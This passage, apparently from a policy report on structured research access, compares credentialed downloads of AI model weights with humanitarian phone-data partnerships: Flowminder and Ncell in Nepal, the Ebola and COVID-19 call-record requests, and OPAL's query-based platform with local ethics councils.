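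By 2026 Meta was using the two simpler options, neither of which required it to judge which researchers could be trusted with a copy of the weights. In July it launched Muse Spark 1.1 together with a programming interface, and in October it published the weights of an 816-billion-parameter model, as it announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open* (2026).

### Proposals for downloads by credentialed researchers

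*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes bringing back the middle option in a stricter form. Developers would keep publishing the weights of most models. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download its weights. The proposal borrows from dbGaP, the US government's archive of genetic and health data, and from UK Biobank, which holds data on half a million volunteers. Such repositories check who applicants are and hold them to security standards.

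*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) similarly reserves the most capable models for vetted organisations and rules out public downloads of their weights. Under this scheme, a developer could lend those organisations copies of the weights or let them work on its own servers.

Meta already vetted applicants in 2023, and that step failed, so requiring credentials alone would only have refined it. Security standards would have been new. They reduce the risk of theft and carelessness but offer little protection against an approved person who wants the weights to be public. Requiring a university to sign as well might help more, because the whole institution could lose access and would have a reason to supervise its staff.

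The number of recipients matters as much as their quality. If each of *n* recipients has the same small, independent chance *p* of leaking the weights, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The percentages in this table are illustrative, since nobody knows the true value of *p*.

| Recipients | Each has a 1% chance of leaking | Each has a 0.1% chance of leaking |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
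| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

If vetting makes every recipient ten times as reliable, the company can serve only about ten times as many people at the same overall risk. A programme might therefore be defensible for a dozen laboratories but not for a whole research field. But a small programme has to turn most people away, and *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) warns that vague rules about who counts as a qualified researcher favour well-resourced applicants in biomedicine. Costly security requirements would probably add to that advantage.

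A deeper problem with credentialed downloads is that they would apply to models the developer considers too dangerous to publish, so the weights it shared would be those whose leak could do the most damage. Özcan and colleagues themselves stress that licences are hard to enforce, and they also suggest sandboxes, a form of remote access. Following Manning's argument, a developer could reduce the danger by sharing only older models that published ones have caught up with. Researchers would then learn about the newest models late.

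As of December 2026, no developer of closed frontier models has publicly announced a programme that gives outside researchers copies of its weights to study. Anthropic had released no open-weight model by July, according to *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026). The nearest case is at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, which announced in August 2025 that OpenAI's o3 was running on its supercomputer Venado, on a classified network (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). OpenAI had said earlier that scientists from three national laboratories would share the machine. The model thus runs outside OpenAI's data centres, but the laboratories use it for national security research and not to study how it works.

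## Flowminder and Ncell after the Nepal earthquake: a non-profit working inside the operator

When an earthquake struck Nepal on 25 April 2015, Flowminder already had an agreement with Ncell, the country's largest mobile operator. Its analysts studied the movements of 12 million phones on a server in Ncell's data centre and exported only aggregated results. This form of remote access meant Ncell did not have to rely on anyone to guard a copy of its records, whereas Meta later relied on researchers to guard their copies of LLaMA.

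### The first test, in Haiti

The method came from Haiti, where an earthquake hit Port-au-Prince on 12 January 2010. Digicel, the country's largest mobile operator, gave researchers anonymised records showing which antenna each phone had used for its first call of the day. In *Improved Response to Disasters and Outbreaks* (2011), Bengtsson, Lu and colleagues followed 1.9 million SIM cards and estimated that 630,000 people who were in Port-au-Prince when the earthquake struck were outside the city 19 days later.

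They compared their results with the figures relief agencies had used at the time, which came largely from counting buses and ships leaving the city. The totals for 17 February were fairly close, at about 580,000 and 511,000, but the two sources differed widely on where people had gone. For two provinces, the official estimate was lower than the number of SIM cards that had moved there. A later UN survey of 2,500 households found a geographical pattern similar to that in the phone data.

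These findings reached relief agencies four months after the earthquake, too late for the early response. Cholera broke out that October, and within 12 hours of receiving Digicel's data, the researchers sent agencies estimates of where people from the outbreak area were going. Digicel then used the analysis to text health advice to every phone that had passed through the area, without the researchers needing to know whose phones they were.

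Bengtsson and colleagues recommended building relationships with operators before emergencies. ACAPS, a non-profit that assesses humanitarian needs, found in its review *Call Detail Records* (2013) that nobody had used the method in a disaster since 2011. ACAPS thought the likely reasons were the technical resources required and, above all, the difficulty of getting data from operators. To get round this, it suggested analysing call records before a disaster and storing the results, because people's earlier movements had been a good predictor of where they would flee.

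### What was ready in Nepal

When the earthquake struck, the agreement with Ncell was in place but the technical system had not been set up. *Rapid and Near Real-Time Assessments of Population Displacement Using Mobile Phone Data* (Wilson, zu Erbach-Schoenberg et al., 2016) says the parties signed the agreement six months earlier, while Flowminder dates it to December 2014, less than five months before the earthquake. The first technical planning meeting was in Kathmandu only a week before the earthquake. Ncell provided access to its records within six days. The team had preliminary results on the ninth day and released a full report on the thirteenth. In that time it set up the server, wrote the code, processed the data and checked the results.

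The records were pseudonymised, with codes replacing the phone numbers. Each day's records arrived by 1 a.m. the next day, and Ncell also supplied earlier records going back to January. The analysts connected to the server remotely. They followed guidelines that the operators' association GSMA had written during the Ebola outbreak, under which records of individuals should stay on the operator's servers. Flowminder's response team had 16 members, but it also produced population maps, so probably fewer than 16 people worked on the records.

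Because the records stayed on its premises, Ncell could let the analysts follow almost all its customers for months, whereas Orange had released only samples. The codes would not have stopped an analyst who knew some of a person's movements from finding that person in the records, so customers' privacy depended on the analysts' honesty and on the limits on what they could take out.

Comparing Nepal with the two emergencies in Haiti, and with a later Haitian earthquake, suggests that preparation saved a lot of time.

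| Event | First results | What existed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Haiti earthquake, January 2010 | After four months | Nothing: the study began after the earthquake |
| Haiti cholera outbreak, October 2010 | Within 12 hours of receiving data | Contact with Digicel and a tested method |
| Nepal earthquake, April 2015 | After nine days | A signed agreement and a tested method |
| Haiti earthquake, August 2021 | After six days | Long-standing agreements and a working data system |

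The methods and software also improved over these years, so the progress was not due to the agreements alone. Nepal is still good evidence for signing early, because the team built nearly everything technical after the earthquake, in less than two weeks. Negotiating a contract in that time would have been much harder, as the Ebola outbreak in West Africa had just shown.

### How the analysts estimated displacement

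The team first assigned each phone one location per day, the antenna that handled its last call, to estimate where the customer spent the night. Only about half of customers called at least every other day, and people also make short trips, so a single day's location was a poor guide to where someone lived. The team therefore took the most frequent daily location over a longer period as the customer's home.

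It then compared three periods. The first, from 1 January to 7 April, showed where people usually lived. The second, from 20 to 24 April, excluded the travel around the Nepali New Year and showed how many people were away from home just before the earthquake. The third was the most recent week of data. Here are five invented customers, some of whom moved from Kathmandu to the nearby district of Nuwakot.

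| Customer | 1 January–7 April | 20–24 April | A week in May |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kathmandu | Kathmandu | Nuwakot |
| 2 | Kathmandu | Nuwakot | Nuwakot |
| 3 | Kathmandu | Kathmandu | Kathmandu |
| 4 | Kathmandu | Kathmandu | No calls |
| 5 | No calls | No calls | Nuwakot |

The method counts only phones that made calls in all three periods, so it excludes customers 4 and 5. Customer 4 may have lost the phone in the earthquake, and customer 5 may be a relief worker who arrived afterwards. Two of the remaining three lived in Kathmandu and were in Nuwakot in May. Customer 2 was already there before the earthquake, so the normal flow is one and the flow above normal is 2 − 1 = 1. This subtraction kept the team from attributing a lot of ordinary movement to the earthquake. It also tends to cancel out errors in guessing people's homes, because those errors affect both counts.

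The last step converts SIM card counts into estimated numbers of people. The multiplier for each pair of districts is their combined population divided by their combined number of active Ncell cards. If two districts together have 800,000 residents and 320,000 active cards, each card stands for 2.5 people, so 10,000 more cards than normal moving from one to the other means an estimated 25,000 more people.

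The population figures came from WorldPop, a research project that estimates how many people live in each 100-metre square. When the team scaled up its data from before the earthquake, the results closely matched the census. This was a weak test because the scaling factors were already based on population estimates. It also couldn't show whether people without phones fled as often as those with them. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that they did not know to what extent family members without phones had moved together with those who had them.

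### What the figures showed and who used them

Wilson and colleagues estimate that 390,000 more people than normal left the Kathmandu Valley soon after the earthquake. Most went to the surrounding districts or to the densely populated south. The districts of Nuwakot and Gorkha each received about 30,000 more people than normal.

However, Flowminder's own account gives an estimate of 500,000 for two weeks after the earthquake, which is 28% higher. Some people may have returned between the dates of the two estimates, or the team may have corrected its method, but neither account explains the difference. Agencies that read the first report should therefore have treated its totals as rough. The broad pattern of where people had gone was probably more reliable, and more useful for deciding where to send supplies.

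The team also tracked how quickly people came back. It counted customers as displaced if they spent at least seven consecutive days away from home during a two-week period after the earthquake. Almost half of them were still away in early May, but by late July the share was at most 15% in any district. Some phones disappeared from the data, and the team assumed their owners had returned at the same rate as everyone else.

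For comparison, *Nepal — Earthquake Displacement Report 2*, from the UN's migration agency (IOM), counted about 117,700 people at 409 displacement sites between 30 April and 8 June. Many displaced people stay with relatives and never appear in such counts, and phone data can help find them. But phone data don't show why somebody left, so the estimate of 390,000 may include people whose houses were intact and who needed no help.

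The UN's office for coordinating humanitarian aid (OCHA) published some of the reports jointly with Flowminder. Anyone could also download a file of above-normal arrivals in each district from the UN's Humanitarian Data Exchange (HDX), according to HDX's *Population movements after the nepal Earthquake v5 up to 19th Aug 2015* (2015). The best evidence that the reports were used comes from Kurt Burja of the World Food Programme, who said the agency used the first report "right away" in its national food security assessment, which helped it decide where to focus support.

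Burja's statement is one of several testimonials that Flowminder published alongside news of an industry award. It shows that a large agency used the figures in its planning, but not that it sent food to different places as a result. There appears to be no independent evaluation of how the reports affected aid. Winowatan, Zahuranec and colleagues write in *Data Collaborative Case Study* that agencies received the analysis to make aid more efficient and targeted, which describes the purpose of the analysis rather than a measured effect.

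Colquhoun and colleagues describe two later cases that come closer to showing that the data changed aid. After floods in Ghana in October 2023, phone data showed that many people had moved to unexpected places, which informed local responders' work. In the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2025, Flowminder's estimates helped a cash aid programme quickly enrol households displaced by conflict. Both accounts come from the operators' own trade association, but each at least includes a specific decision that the data influenced.

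### Who is responsible for the data

Winowatan and colleagues classify Flowminder as a trusted intermediary because it analyses an operator's records and shares the findings but not the records. In Flowminder's current partnerships, the operator is always the data controller and Flowminder is the data processor, terms that come from European data protection law. A controller decides why and how to use personal data and bears the main legal responsibility. A processor handles the data on the controller's instructions and may not use it for its own purposes, though it has legal duties too.

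An intermediary also greatly reduces the number of people an operator must vet. *FlowKit*, by Power, Thom and colleagues, reports more than 400 humanitarian operations after Hurricane Matthew struck Haiti in 2016. No operator could have checked that many organisations in a few days. Digicel instead worked with Flowminder and the World Food Programme, and other agencies could consult the published maps.

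In December 2018, Flowminder agreed a contract of this kind with Vodafone Ghana and the country's statistical office. *Using Mobile Data for Health Monitoring*, a case study by SDSN TReNDS, a research network on development data, describes the terms in detail. Pseudonymised records must stay on Vodafone's servers, where only approved staff from approved organisations can work with them. The statistical office receives totals for sub-districts and may use them only to measure internal migration and produce development indicators. It had wanted separate figures for men and women but gave up on them because of concerns about data security.

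Negotiating this agreement took 13 months, although the parties largely agreed on what they wanted. They had planned a non-binding memorandum, but Ghana's data protection regulator required a formal contract and asked them to justify Flowminder's involvement. The statistical office had no lawyers and relied on the finance ministry's. During the talks, the government also changed and new European privacy rules came into force.

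Flowminder has since turned much of its method into free software called FlowKit, which runs behind an operator's firewall. The operator's engineers can install it, and analysts elsewhere can then request aggregated results through a controlled interface that records what they do. This moves the arrangement closer to question-and-answer access. GSMA (2022) reports that Digicel Haiti installed a demonstration version without help. It also says FlowKit has shortened the time operators take to decide whether to join a humanitarian project, but GSMA helped pay for the software and has an interest in its success.

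### Who pays

Relief agencies usually get the results free, so somebody else has to pay for the work. The Rockefeller Foundation supported the work in Nepal. In Ghana, Vodafone provided the data for free, and the Vodafone Foundation and the Hewlett Foundation paid for Flowminder's services and for training. Flowminder developed FlowKit with GSMA and the Digital Impact Alliance, whose backers include the Gates Foundation and the Swedish government.

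Flowminder thus depends on operators for data and sometimes on their foundations for money. The Ghana contract also lets Vodafone review and approve documents and datasets before publication. Flowminder negotiated an open licence for the results, but the licence covers only what Vodafone lets Flowminder publish. An intermediary that embarrassed an operator could lose its access, and other operators would probably notice.

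Ties were closer in Nepal. Flowminder shared its industry award with Ncell and TeliaSonera, the Swedish company that then controlled Ncell. One of Flowminder's founders, Erik Wetter, worked at the Stockholm School of Economics, which had TeliaSonera as a corporate partner, according to the school's *SSE researcher supporting Nepal earthquake recovery*. Most of the people who wrote the main paper on the project belonged to Flowminder, and they declared no competing interests.

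Ncell had little reason to care whether displaced people had gone to Nuwakot or Gorkha, and none of this suggests that the figures from Nepal were biased in its favour. Flowminder's dependence on Ncell would matter more if the research could damage the company, for instance by showing that its network had failed in poor districts. Outside evaluators of an AI model are always closer to that situation, because they are judging the company's own product.

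### How the practice stands in 2026

Colquhoun and colleagues reviewed more than 70 humanitarian uses of phone data and consulted over 25 operators, agencies and other organisations. They conclude that agreements typically take 12 to 18 months and that attempts to start during a crisis rarely succeed. When phone data did help a response in time, the partners had usually prepared beforehand. Operators now seldom hand over copies of their records, except to trusted academic partners. Some have their own staff run the outsiders' methods, so no outsider handles the records.

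The most developed example of preparation is in the Philippines. The operator Globe supplies aggregated data to a UN-led system called DISHA, which updates its maps of population movement every day, even when there is no disaster, so humanitarian organisations can consult them as soon as a typhoon strikes. Even this partnership began with a legal workaround, because the UN's special legal status made a direct contract difficult. In 2025 the system supported the response to six emergencies that affected more than 5.6 million people, though the data did not necessarily help all of them.

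Funding remains a weak point. Almost all the projects in the review began in operators' charitable foundations or social responsibility departments, which can approve short-term help quickly but rarely pay for permanent staff and systems. In Haiti, the partners tried to divide the cost of maintaining the data system among several humanitarian organisations. This was hard to sustain because donors preferred to make one-off contributions and let everyone use the results free, so no one had much reason to keep paying. Ghana has a more stable arrangement. The analysis is part of the national statistical office's regular work, and the same system serves health planning and migration statistics between disasters.

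## Ebola in 2014 and COVID-19 in 2020: asking for call records in an epidemic

When Ebola spread through Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone in 2014, researchers had no agreement with mobile operators there like the one Flowminder would sign with Ncell a few months before the Nepal earthquake. They spent much of the year asking for call records, and by late October the operators had still not given them access. In 2020 the World Bank made similar requests for COVID-19 in 41 countries and had usable data from nine of them within a year.

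### The requests during the Ebola epidemic

Flowminder began talking to local mobile operators soon after the first signs of the outbreak, according to The Economist's *Waiting on hold* (2014). It wanted to map where people were, where they were travelling, and how health warnings and travel advice changed their movements. The operators' association GSMA then took the lead so that researchers could make a joint request, and several UN agencies joined when the crisis worsened in the summer. After many discussions in September, the effort failed. GSMA works for its members and could not lead them, and the UN agencies turned to other problems.

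CGAP's *Big Data for Good* reports that one operator in Sierra Leone received about five requests a week to analyse its data for the fight against Ebola. Consultants and firms were already constantly asking African operators for customer data, so staff had to distinguish serious epidemiologists from people looking for business.

The Economist thought that regulators in each country would have to order mobile operators to open the records to selected researchers, who would sign agreements on how to use them. It named privacy and the fear of exposing commercial information to rivals as obstacles, but it thought the main one was that nobody had used call records in an emergency like this, which made it hard to bring the parties together at a level high enough to decide. Digicel's help during Haiti's cholera outbreak was only a partial precedent because it involved one operator in one country.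 At the last minute, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecoms standards, added a single meeting on call records to its diplomatic conference in South Korea that October.

One small project did go ahead in Liberia. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised the health ministry and the phone companies on analysing aggregated data about calls to the national Ebola helpline, and local researchers did the analysis. The Economist regretted that the best-qualified people could not see the data, but a project that sent no data abroad and used only totals was much easier to approve.

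### Old records in place of new ones

Without current records, researchers relied on older ones from other countries. *Containing the Ebola Outbreak* (Wesolowski, Buckee and colleagues, 2014) used three sets of call records. Two were the long-term movement records from Orange's Data for Development challenges, covering Ivory Coast in 2011–12 and Senegal in 2013. Using the Senegalese records for Ebola required an exceptional authorisation. The third set covered nearly 15 million customers in Kenya in 2008–09.

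None of these records showed journeys within Guinea, Liberia or Sierra Leone. The researchers used them to build models that predict travel from the sizes of two places and the distance between them. *Key data for outbreak evaluation* calls these gravity models. In a simple one, a place attracts travellers in proportion to its population divided by the square of its distance. A city of 200,000 people 100 kilometres away attracts as many travellers as a town of 50,000 people 50 kilometres away, because 200,000/100² and 50,000/50² both equal 20. Researchers can use phone records to measure how quickly travel actually falls with distance, then apply that rate to a country for which they have only a population map.

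Wesolowski and colleagues acknowledged that their models took no account of travel restrictions or of people changing their behaviour. If soldiers closed the road to the city, for example, the predicted number of travellers would stay the same. They thought the models probably still captured the most important routes. The epidemic had begun where the three countries meet, but they had no phone data on journeys across borders, so they made rough estimates from census questions about migration.

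Operators in the affected countries eventually supplied records. *Call detail record (CDR) analysis* (Shibasaki 2017), a report for ITU, analysed data from June and July 2015 from the Liberian operators Lonestar, Cellcom and Novafone, covering about 765,000 active users on an average day. Health workers were already containing the epidemic by then. The report also measured border crossings, which Wesolowski and colleagues had been unable to do. It found about 5,000 Liberian users a day on networks in Sierra Leone and 4,000 in Guinea, and more movement between villages near the border than to and from central areas. Some of these people may never have left Liberia, since a phone near a border can connect to an antenna on the other side. Even so, health officials could have used such figures a year earlier.

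ITU ran a similar analysis of 1.8 billion records from Sierra Leone for the same two months. *Anonymity Preserving IoT-Based COVID-19 and Other Infectious Disease Contact Tracing Model* reports that the authorities used the results to manage containment. This is doubtful, because Shibasaki's Liberian analysis used road maps from late December 2015, when the epidemic was almost over.

### Privacy law as an obstacle and as a safeguard

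Many researchers thought that privacy worries had kept useful data from them. In *Enabling Humanitarian Use of Mobile Phone Data*, de Montjoye, Kendall and Kerry (2014) argued that unclear laws and a lack of accepted practices made it needlessly hard for operators to share data. Privacy laws increasingly protect any information that could identify someone. Because re-identification can never be ruled out with detailed call records, a strict reading of these laws forbids almost all sharing, even when the risk is very small. De Montjoye and his colleagues wanted regulators to weigh that risk against the benefits and to give special consideration to uses that could prevent serious harm.

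They also worked out what an operator could release to study the spread of a disease like malaria or Ebola. Each month for a year, the operator would draw a new sample of 5% of its customers and change the codes, much as Orange did in its challenges. It would give locations only by areas of about 17 antennas and times only by 12-hour periods. They estimated that someone who knew four places and times for a customer in one month's sample would have about a 20% chance of picking out that customer's records, and someone who knew ten would have a 55% chance. About 46% of customers would be in at least one sample over the year, so even a small risk would affect many people.

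Wesolowski and colleagues suggested a much less intrusive approach, in which operators would themselves count the journeys between towns or districts and share only the totals. The totals would often be enough for planning a response. The suggestion appeared on 29 September, when the joint effort was already failing.

Sean McDonald of FrontlineSMS, a text-messaging project, reached the opposite conclusion. His *Ebola: A Big Data Disaster* (2016) argues that the requests bypassed Liberian and regional law and that their supporters treated a disaster as a licence to experiment. It draws on both privacy and property law. Customers had not consented to having their records used to trace their contacts or sent abroad. Supporters described the possible benefits in detail but examined the possible harms less rigorously, apparently assuming that things could not get worse.

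*Big data, ebola data, + responsible data* (Brugh, 2016) summarises a discussion of the paper, during which McDonald talked about emergency powers. Most governments have such powers, and almost all are subject to some check. But nobody has settled how large an emergency must be to justify using them on phone records, and a government that gains power from public fear has a reason to keep people afraid. As an example of the danger, Brugh cites South Korea, which quarantined 17,000 people during an outbreak of the respiratory disease MERS without explaining how it chose them or when it would release them.

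McDonald's objection is strongest against using call records for contact tracing, because tracing requires names. It is weaker against using totals of journeys between districts, although a government could still use those totals to seal off a district. Brugh writes as if operators had handed over identifiable records for contact tracing during the epidemic, which does not fit The Economist's account. The Liberian data of 2015 had codes in place of identity numbers. Shibasaki treated this as complete protection, but the research on unicity shows that it was not.

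The researchers' complaint is also only partly justified. Privacy was one of several obstacles, and an order from each country's regulator could apparently have allowed the data to be shared legally. McDonald's point about checks on emergency powers would have applied to that order. A regulator could have limited the request to totals, set an end date and named the people allowed to use the data.

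### What movement data could have added to contact tracing

Susan Erikson, an anthropologist who was doing fieldwork in Freetown when the outbreak began, thinks the records would have been of little use anyway. *Cell Phones as an Anticipatory Technology* (Erikson 2018) draws on more than 70 interviews by a team of four in Sierra Leone. People there lent, swapped and gave away their phones. A 17-year-old student had owned six phones in five years and had three at the time of the interview. An HIV counsellor had four, one for each network, because calls between networks were expensive. A phone was therefore a poor guide to where any one person was. Near the site of the first outbreak, thousands of people had no network coverage.

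Erikson also objects to the model for the idea, a 2012 study that combined estimated locations from Kenyan phone records with estimated infection rates to show how travellers spread malaria. Ebola spreads directly from person to person, and health workers contained it by going door to door to find each patient's contacts, work that estimates could not replace. Erikson concludes that phone data had "no demonstrative effect" on containment.

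That conclusion is true, but it is little evidence of whether the records could have helped, because researchers did not get them in time. Erikson also mostly criticises the use of more precise data than Wesolowski and colleagues had asked for. Erikson's paper describes call records as stored on the SIM card and phones as leaving a trace at every antenna they pass, but neither is true of call detail records.

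Phone sharing matters less when analysts count journeys between districts. If a woman lends her phone to a cousin who takes it from Freetown to Bo, the records wrongly show her travelling, but somebody did make the journey. Owning several phones is a bigger problem. The counsellor would count as four travellers if the records of all four networks were combined, and scaling the totals to the census would correct for this only on average. Wesolowski and colleagues cite evidence that such biases have little effect on general travel patterns, but nobody had tested this in Sierra Leone during an epidemic.

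No correction to call records can recover the movements of people without coverage. In a passage quoted in LIRNEasia's *Give big data, or be forced* (2014), The Economist conceded that most West Africans did not own a phone, but it still thought call records were better than simulations based on outdated statistics.

Contact tracers start from a known patient, so they cannot tell which district will have its first patient next. Totals of how many people travel between districts could have helped with this. Suppose one in 5,000 residents of district A is infected, and each week 10,000 residents travel to district B and 500 to district C. If infected people travel as often as everyone else, B can expect two infected visitors a week and C one every ten weeks. Officials who can prepare only one district should choose B. B would still need contact tracers, because the totals don't show which travellers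 are infected.

Some evidence suggests that such forecasts can work. *Predicting the extinction of Ebola spreading in Liberia due to mitigation strategies* describes a model of travel between Liberia's 15 counties that starts with a case in Lofa county on 17 March 2014. The dates on which Ebola was reported in 12 of the other 14 counties fell within the model's 95% range. The comparison was made after the epidemic had spread, however, and matching known dates is easier than forecasting them. The model also suggests that reducing travel by 80% would have delayed Ebola's arrival by only a few weeks. That would be a small benefit from a travel ban, but a few weeks' warning could be valuable to a county with no treatment beds.

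People's reasons for travelling also affect the risk. *Contextualizing mobility during the Ebola epidemic in Liberia* (Fallah, Lavalah and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews and focus groups at five sites. Some people had left home to escape stigma or to join relatives, where they thought they would be safer. Others had travelled to burials or to find food. Models that used old call records would have missed many of these journeys. Current records would have included some, but ten people going to the burial of an Ebola victim may spread more disease than a thousand going to market, and call records don't show why people travel.

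Current totals would therefore probably have been useful for deciding where to send staff and equipment, if any were available. Supporters of sharing phone data acknowledged in the World Economic Forum's *Can mobile data help fight Ebola?* (2014) that protective gear and trained medical staff were far higher priorities. Erikson adds that getting data to laboratories in Boston took up effort that phone companies could have spent on communications for medical teams. The companies supplied so little data that this probably took little effort in 2014, but it would have taken more if they had agreed to every request.

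### Whose good a public good serves

Aid and development organisations often call phone data a public good because it can fill gaps in national statistics and guide help in emergencies. Taylor (2016), in *The ethics of big data as a public good*, asks which public and whose good they mean. Taylor examines the balance of power behind the phrase and how people's incentives shape their ethical positions.

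The Ebola requests fit this description fairly well. Researchers who argued for access could gain data and publications as well as help patients. Operators that cited privacy were also protecting commercial information. Vodafone later argued in *Data sharing and collaborations with Telco data during the COVID-19 pandemic* that sharing should be voluntary and that operators should be paid fairly for their investment. These interests don't make the arguments wrong. But the customers, whose movements were at issue, had no representative in the talks that The Economist described. *Public health research using cell phone derived mobility data in sub-Saharan Africa* describes customers' consent to the original data collection as minimally informed and questionably voluntary.

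A simple test would be to ask what people in the affected area get in return. A daily table that helps their health ministry place clinics has a much better claim to the name than individual records that foreign laboratories use mainly for papers.

### The World Bank's requests in 41 countries

When COVID-19 arrived, the World Bank asked for counts of phones in each area and of movements between areas, not copies of individual records. In some countries, its researchers wrote the code and the operator's staff ran it on the operator's system. In others, the researchers worked remotely on the operator's server. Only totals left the premises, and the researchers removed any total based on 15 or fewer SIM cards. McDonald's objection to sending identifiable records abroad would hardly apply to this design, so privacy should have been less of an obstacle than in 2014.

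The Bank considered 41 countries, 28 of them in Africa, and pursued access in 37. After seven months, operators had agreed in 16 countries, but only five also had the government approvals they needed. Four more had them by the end of the first year. Three of the other seven were holding presidential elections, and their governments considered even aggregated movement data too sensitive. Three were still in discussions, and in one the data cost too much.

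The Bank's researchers had three main routes to the data. They could sign an agreement with an operator, go through a government agency (usually the telecoms regulator), or use an organisation that already had access. Four of the nine successes came through the headquarters of two multinational operators, two through individual local operators, two through regulators and one through an intermediary. An agreement with a headquarters could cover several countries at once. Vodafone's covered four, though the work did not go ahead in all of them. Local operators were considerably faster. Regulators could combine the records of several operators, which reduces the bias of relying on one company's customers.

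The reasons for failure overlapped, and the Bank counted only some of them.

| Type of obstacle | What went wrong | How common it was |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Rules differed between countries, and ministries or regulators withheld approval even where the law allowed sharing | The main obstacle in almost half of the attempts |
| Incentives | Operators did not want to pay lawyers and engineers for a project that earned nothing, or preferred to keep to one existing partner | No contract in almost a fifth of the attempts; price the main obstacle in one |
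| Skills | Agencies lacked people who could use the results, and some operators lacked analysts or spare staff | Not counted |
| Trust | Officials felt that others were going around them, and operators feared for their licences and reputations | Not counted |

The pandemic gave everyone a strong reason to agree, but it also left them with less time. Operators had to serve millions of people who were suddenly working from home. Governments were receiving many offers of new technology and could not easily judge which were worth pursuing. European data protection law allows some use of personal data in an epidemic without each person's permission, but only under certain conditions, and a national government may still refuse for political reasons. More governments than ever were also asking operators for data directly, in some places with few safeguards, which probably made operators and the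 public more wary.

In several of the nine countries, the Bank could build on existing arrangements. One operator had supplied data for a cholera model, so the contract, the approvals and a working relationship were already in place. In another country, a government agency was already receiving data from every operator for a transport project and readily agreed to use it for COVID-19. The University of Tokyo had been working with regulators in two countries and handled the negotiations and the analysis. Successful projects also had an official who wanted the results. Most participating operators gave the data for free as part of their social responsibility work.

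This is good evidence that preparation helps, but the Bank did not report how many of the failed attempts had similar advantages. Earlier agreements sometimes prevented sharing. In one African country, an intermediary was already analysing an operator's records for the health ministry, but the contract allowed only those parties to use the results, so the Bank could not get them. Elsewhere, an operator agreed to sign with one organisation and let it pass the totals to the others on the project. A contract prepared for emergencies should therefore specify who else may receive the results, and the same would apply to a contract that lets outsiders investigate an AI incident at short notice.

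In one country, researchers built a model from the movement data and census and health surveys to simulate how the virus would spread under different policies, and gave it to the government's COVID-19 research group. In others, officials received dashboards of daily changes in movement. There is no measure of how many infections this prevented. For some countries the data came only after the first lockdowns had begun to ease, and the Bank's researchers turned to questions about vaccines and food supplies.

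## OPAL: answering questions instead of handing over records

In some of the World Bank's COVID-19 projects, an operator's staff ran code that outside researchers had written. The Open Algorithms project (OPAL) had set out in 2017 to offer this as a permanent service. Its founders included Orange, Imperial College London, the MIT Media Lab, the World Economic Forum and Data-Pop Alliance, a non-profit that works on data for development. They planned pilots with Sonatel in Senegal, Telefónica in Colombia and the two countries' statistical offices.

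OPAL used the question-and-answer model. Its slogan was to send the code to the data, an idea others have since applied to AI models. De Cordes, de Montjoye and Smoreda, three of the people behind the project, explained the reasoning in *OPAL* (2017), a newsletter article for Orange. Researchers nearly always want totals, but each project needs different ones. Planners of a new bridge need counts of journeys within a city at rush hour, while malaria researchers need counts of journeys between regions, so no fixed set of published tables would serve both.

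### How a question travels through the system

Suppose a health ministry wants to know how many people travelled from Thiès to Dakar on a certain day. Someone first has to write an algorithm that counts such journeys and publish its code for other scientists to review. Engineers then test whether it works and respects privacy, and a local ethics body considers what the ministry will do with the answers. Once all three groups approve the algorithm, it goes into the platform's library, and the ministry can run it for other days and cities without writing any code.

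The ministry sends the name of the algorithm, the two cities and the date. The platform checks that the ministry has permission and runs the algorithm on Sonatel's server, behind the company's firewall, on records with codes in place of phone numbers. OPAL Project's *OPAL Algorithms* (2018), the published code library, shows that the algorithm runs in a sandbox, which limits what the code can reach, and receives one customer's records at a time. In this example, it returns 1 for a customer who made the journey and 0 for everyone else. The platform gives customers new codes for every run, so nobody can use the codes to connect one run with another.

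The platform then adds up the results. Before releasing the total, it applies safeguards, such as the minimum group size and random noise that de Montjoye and colleagues suggest for such systems. If the total is 3,162, the minimum is 15 people and the noise is −3, the total passes and the ministry receives the answer 3,159. The platform logs the request and signs the answer digitally so that others can verify where it came from.

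Sonatel never hands over a copy of its records, and the ministry never sees them. But the design makes some research harder. An algorithm that processes one customer's records at a time can count that customer's contacts, but not the contacts of those contacts. Researchers with a question that the library does not cover also have to wait for a new algorithm and three approvals.

### The local ethics council

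OPAL's founders recognised that a total that looks harmless can still endanger a group, so they planned an ethics council for each country, called the Council for the Orientation of Development and Ethics (CODE). A status report by the OPAL Project (2018) describes councils of 10 to 12 organisations, each sending one unpaid representative for a year. Members would meet every three months under a non-disclosure agreement. They would advise on an algorithm's purpose, bias, legal compliance and who should receive the answers. They would also hear disputes and complaints from communities.

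It is unclear whether a council could stop an algorithm from running. De Cordes and colleagues write that an algorithm can run only after the governance body has validated it, which amounts to a veto. The status report mostly describes the council's role as advisory, and Data-Pop Alliance's *The CODE for Building Participatory and Ethical Data Projects* calls the council an advisory group. The operator's power was much clearer, since it could cut off all access, for example during a conflict. A council that meets four times a year would also be too slow to review a new question in an epidemic, unless it had approved the algorithm beforehand or could hold an emergency meeting.

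The council has lasted longer than the pilots. Data-Pop Alliance has included one in most of its projects since 2020.

### What the pilots delivered

The French Development Agency (AFD) provided €1.5 million for the two pilots, according to an early paper by the OPAL Project. By May 2018, six testers in Senegal and five in Colombia had begun work in fields such as health, education and transport. In Senegal, the first version showed testers only population densities, call volumes and migration figures that the project had calculated in advance from 2013 records. They could explore possible uses for these figures, as they could with published tables, but could not run new queries on current records.

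The real system was to follow in a second version, which SDSN TReNDS's *Participatory Design of Data-Projects* (2018) says was planned for mid-2018, when the pilots were also due to end. By May the project was aiming for the end of the year instead, with three algorithms available to key users. It had signed a memorandum with Sonatel only in April.

The team did finish a platform. Oehmichen, Jain and colleagues (2019) described it in a conference paper, also called *OPAL*, with a population density algorithm as the example. Jain, one of the developers, writes that partners helped to deploy it in both countries. But there appears to be no published count of the questions it answered, or published example of a decision that an answer changed. The €1.5 million pilots produced open-source software, training and a model for ethics councils, but little public evidence that the service worked for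 the people it was meant to help.

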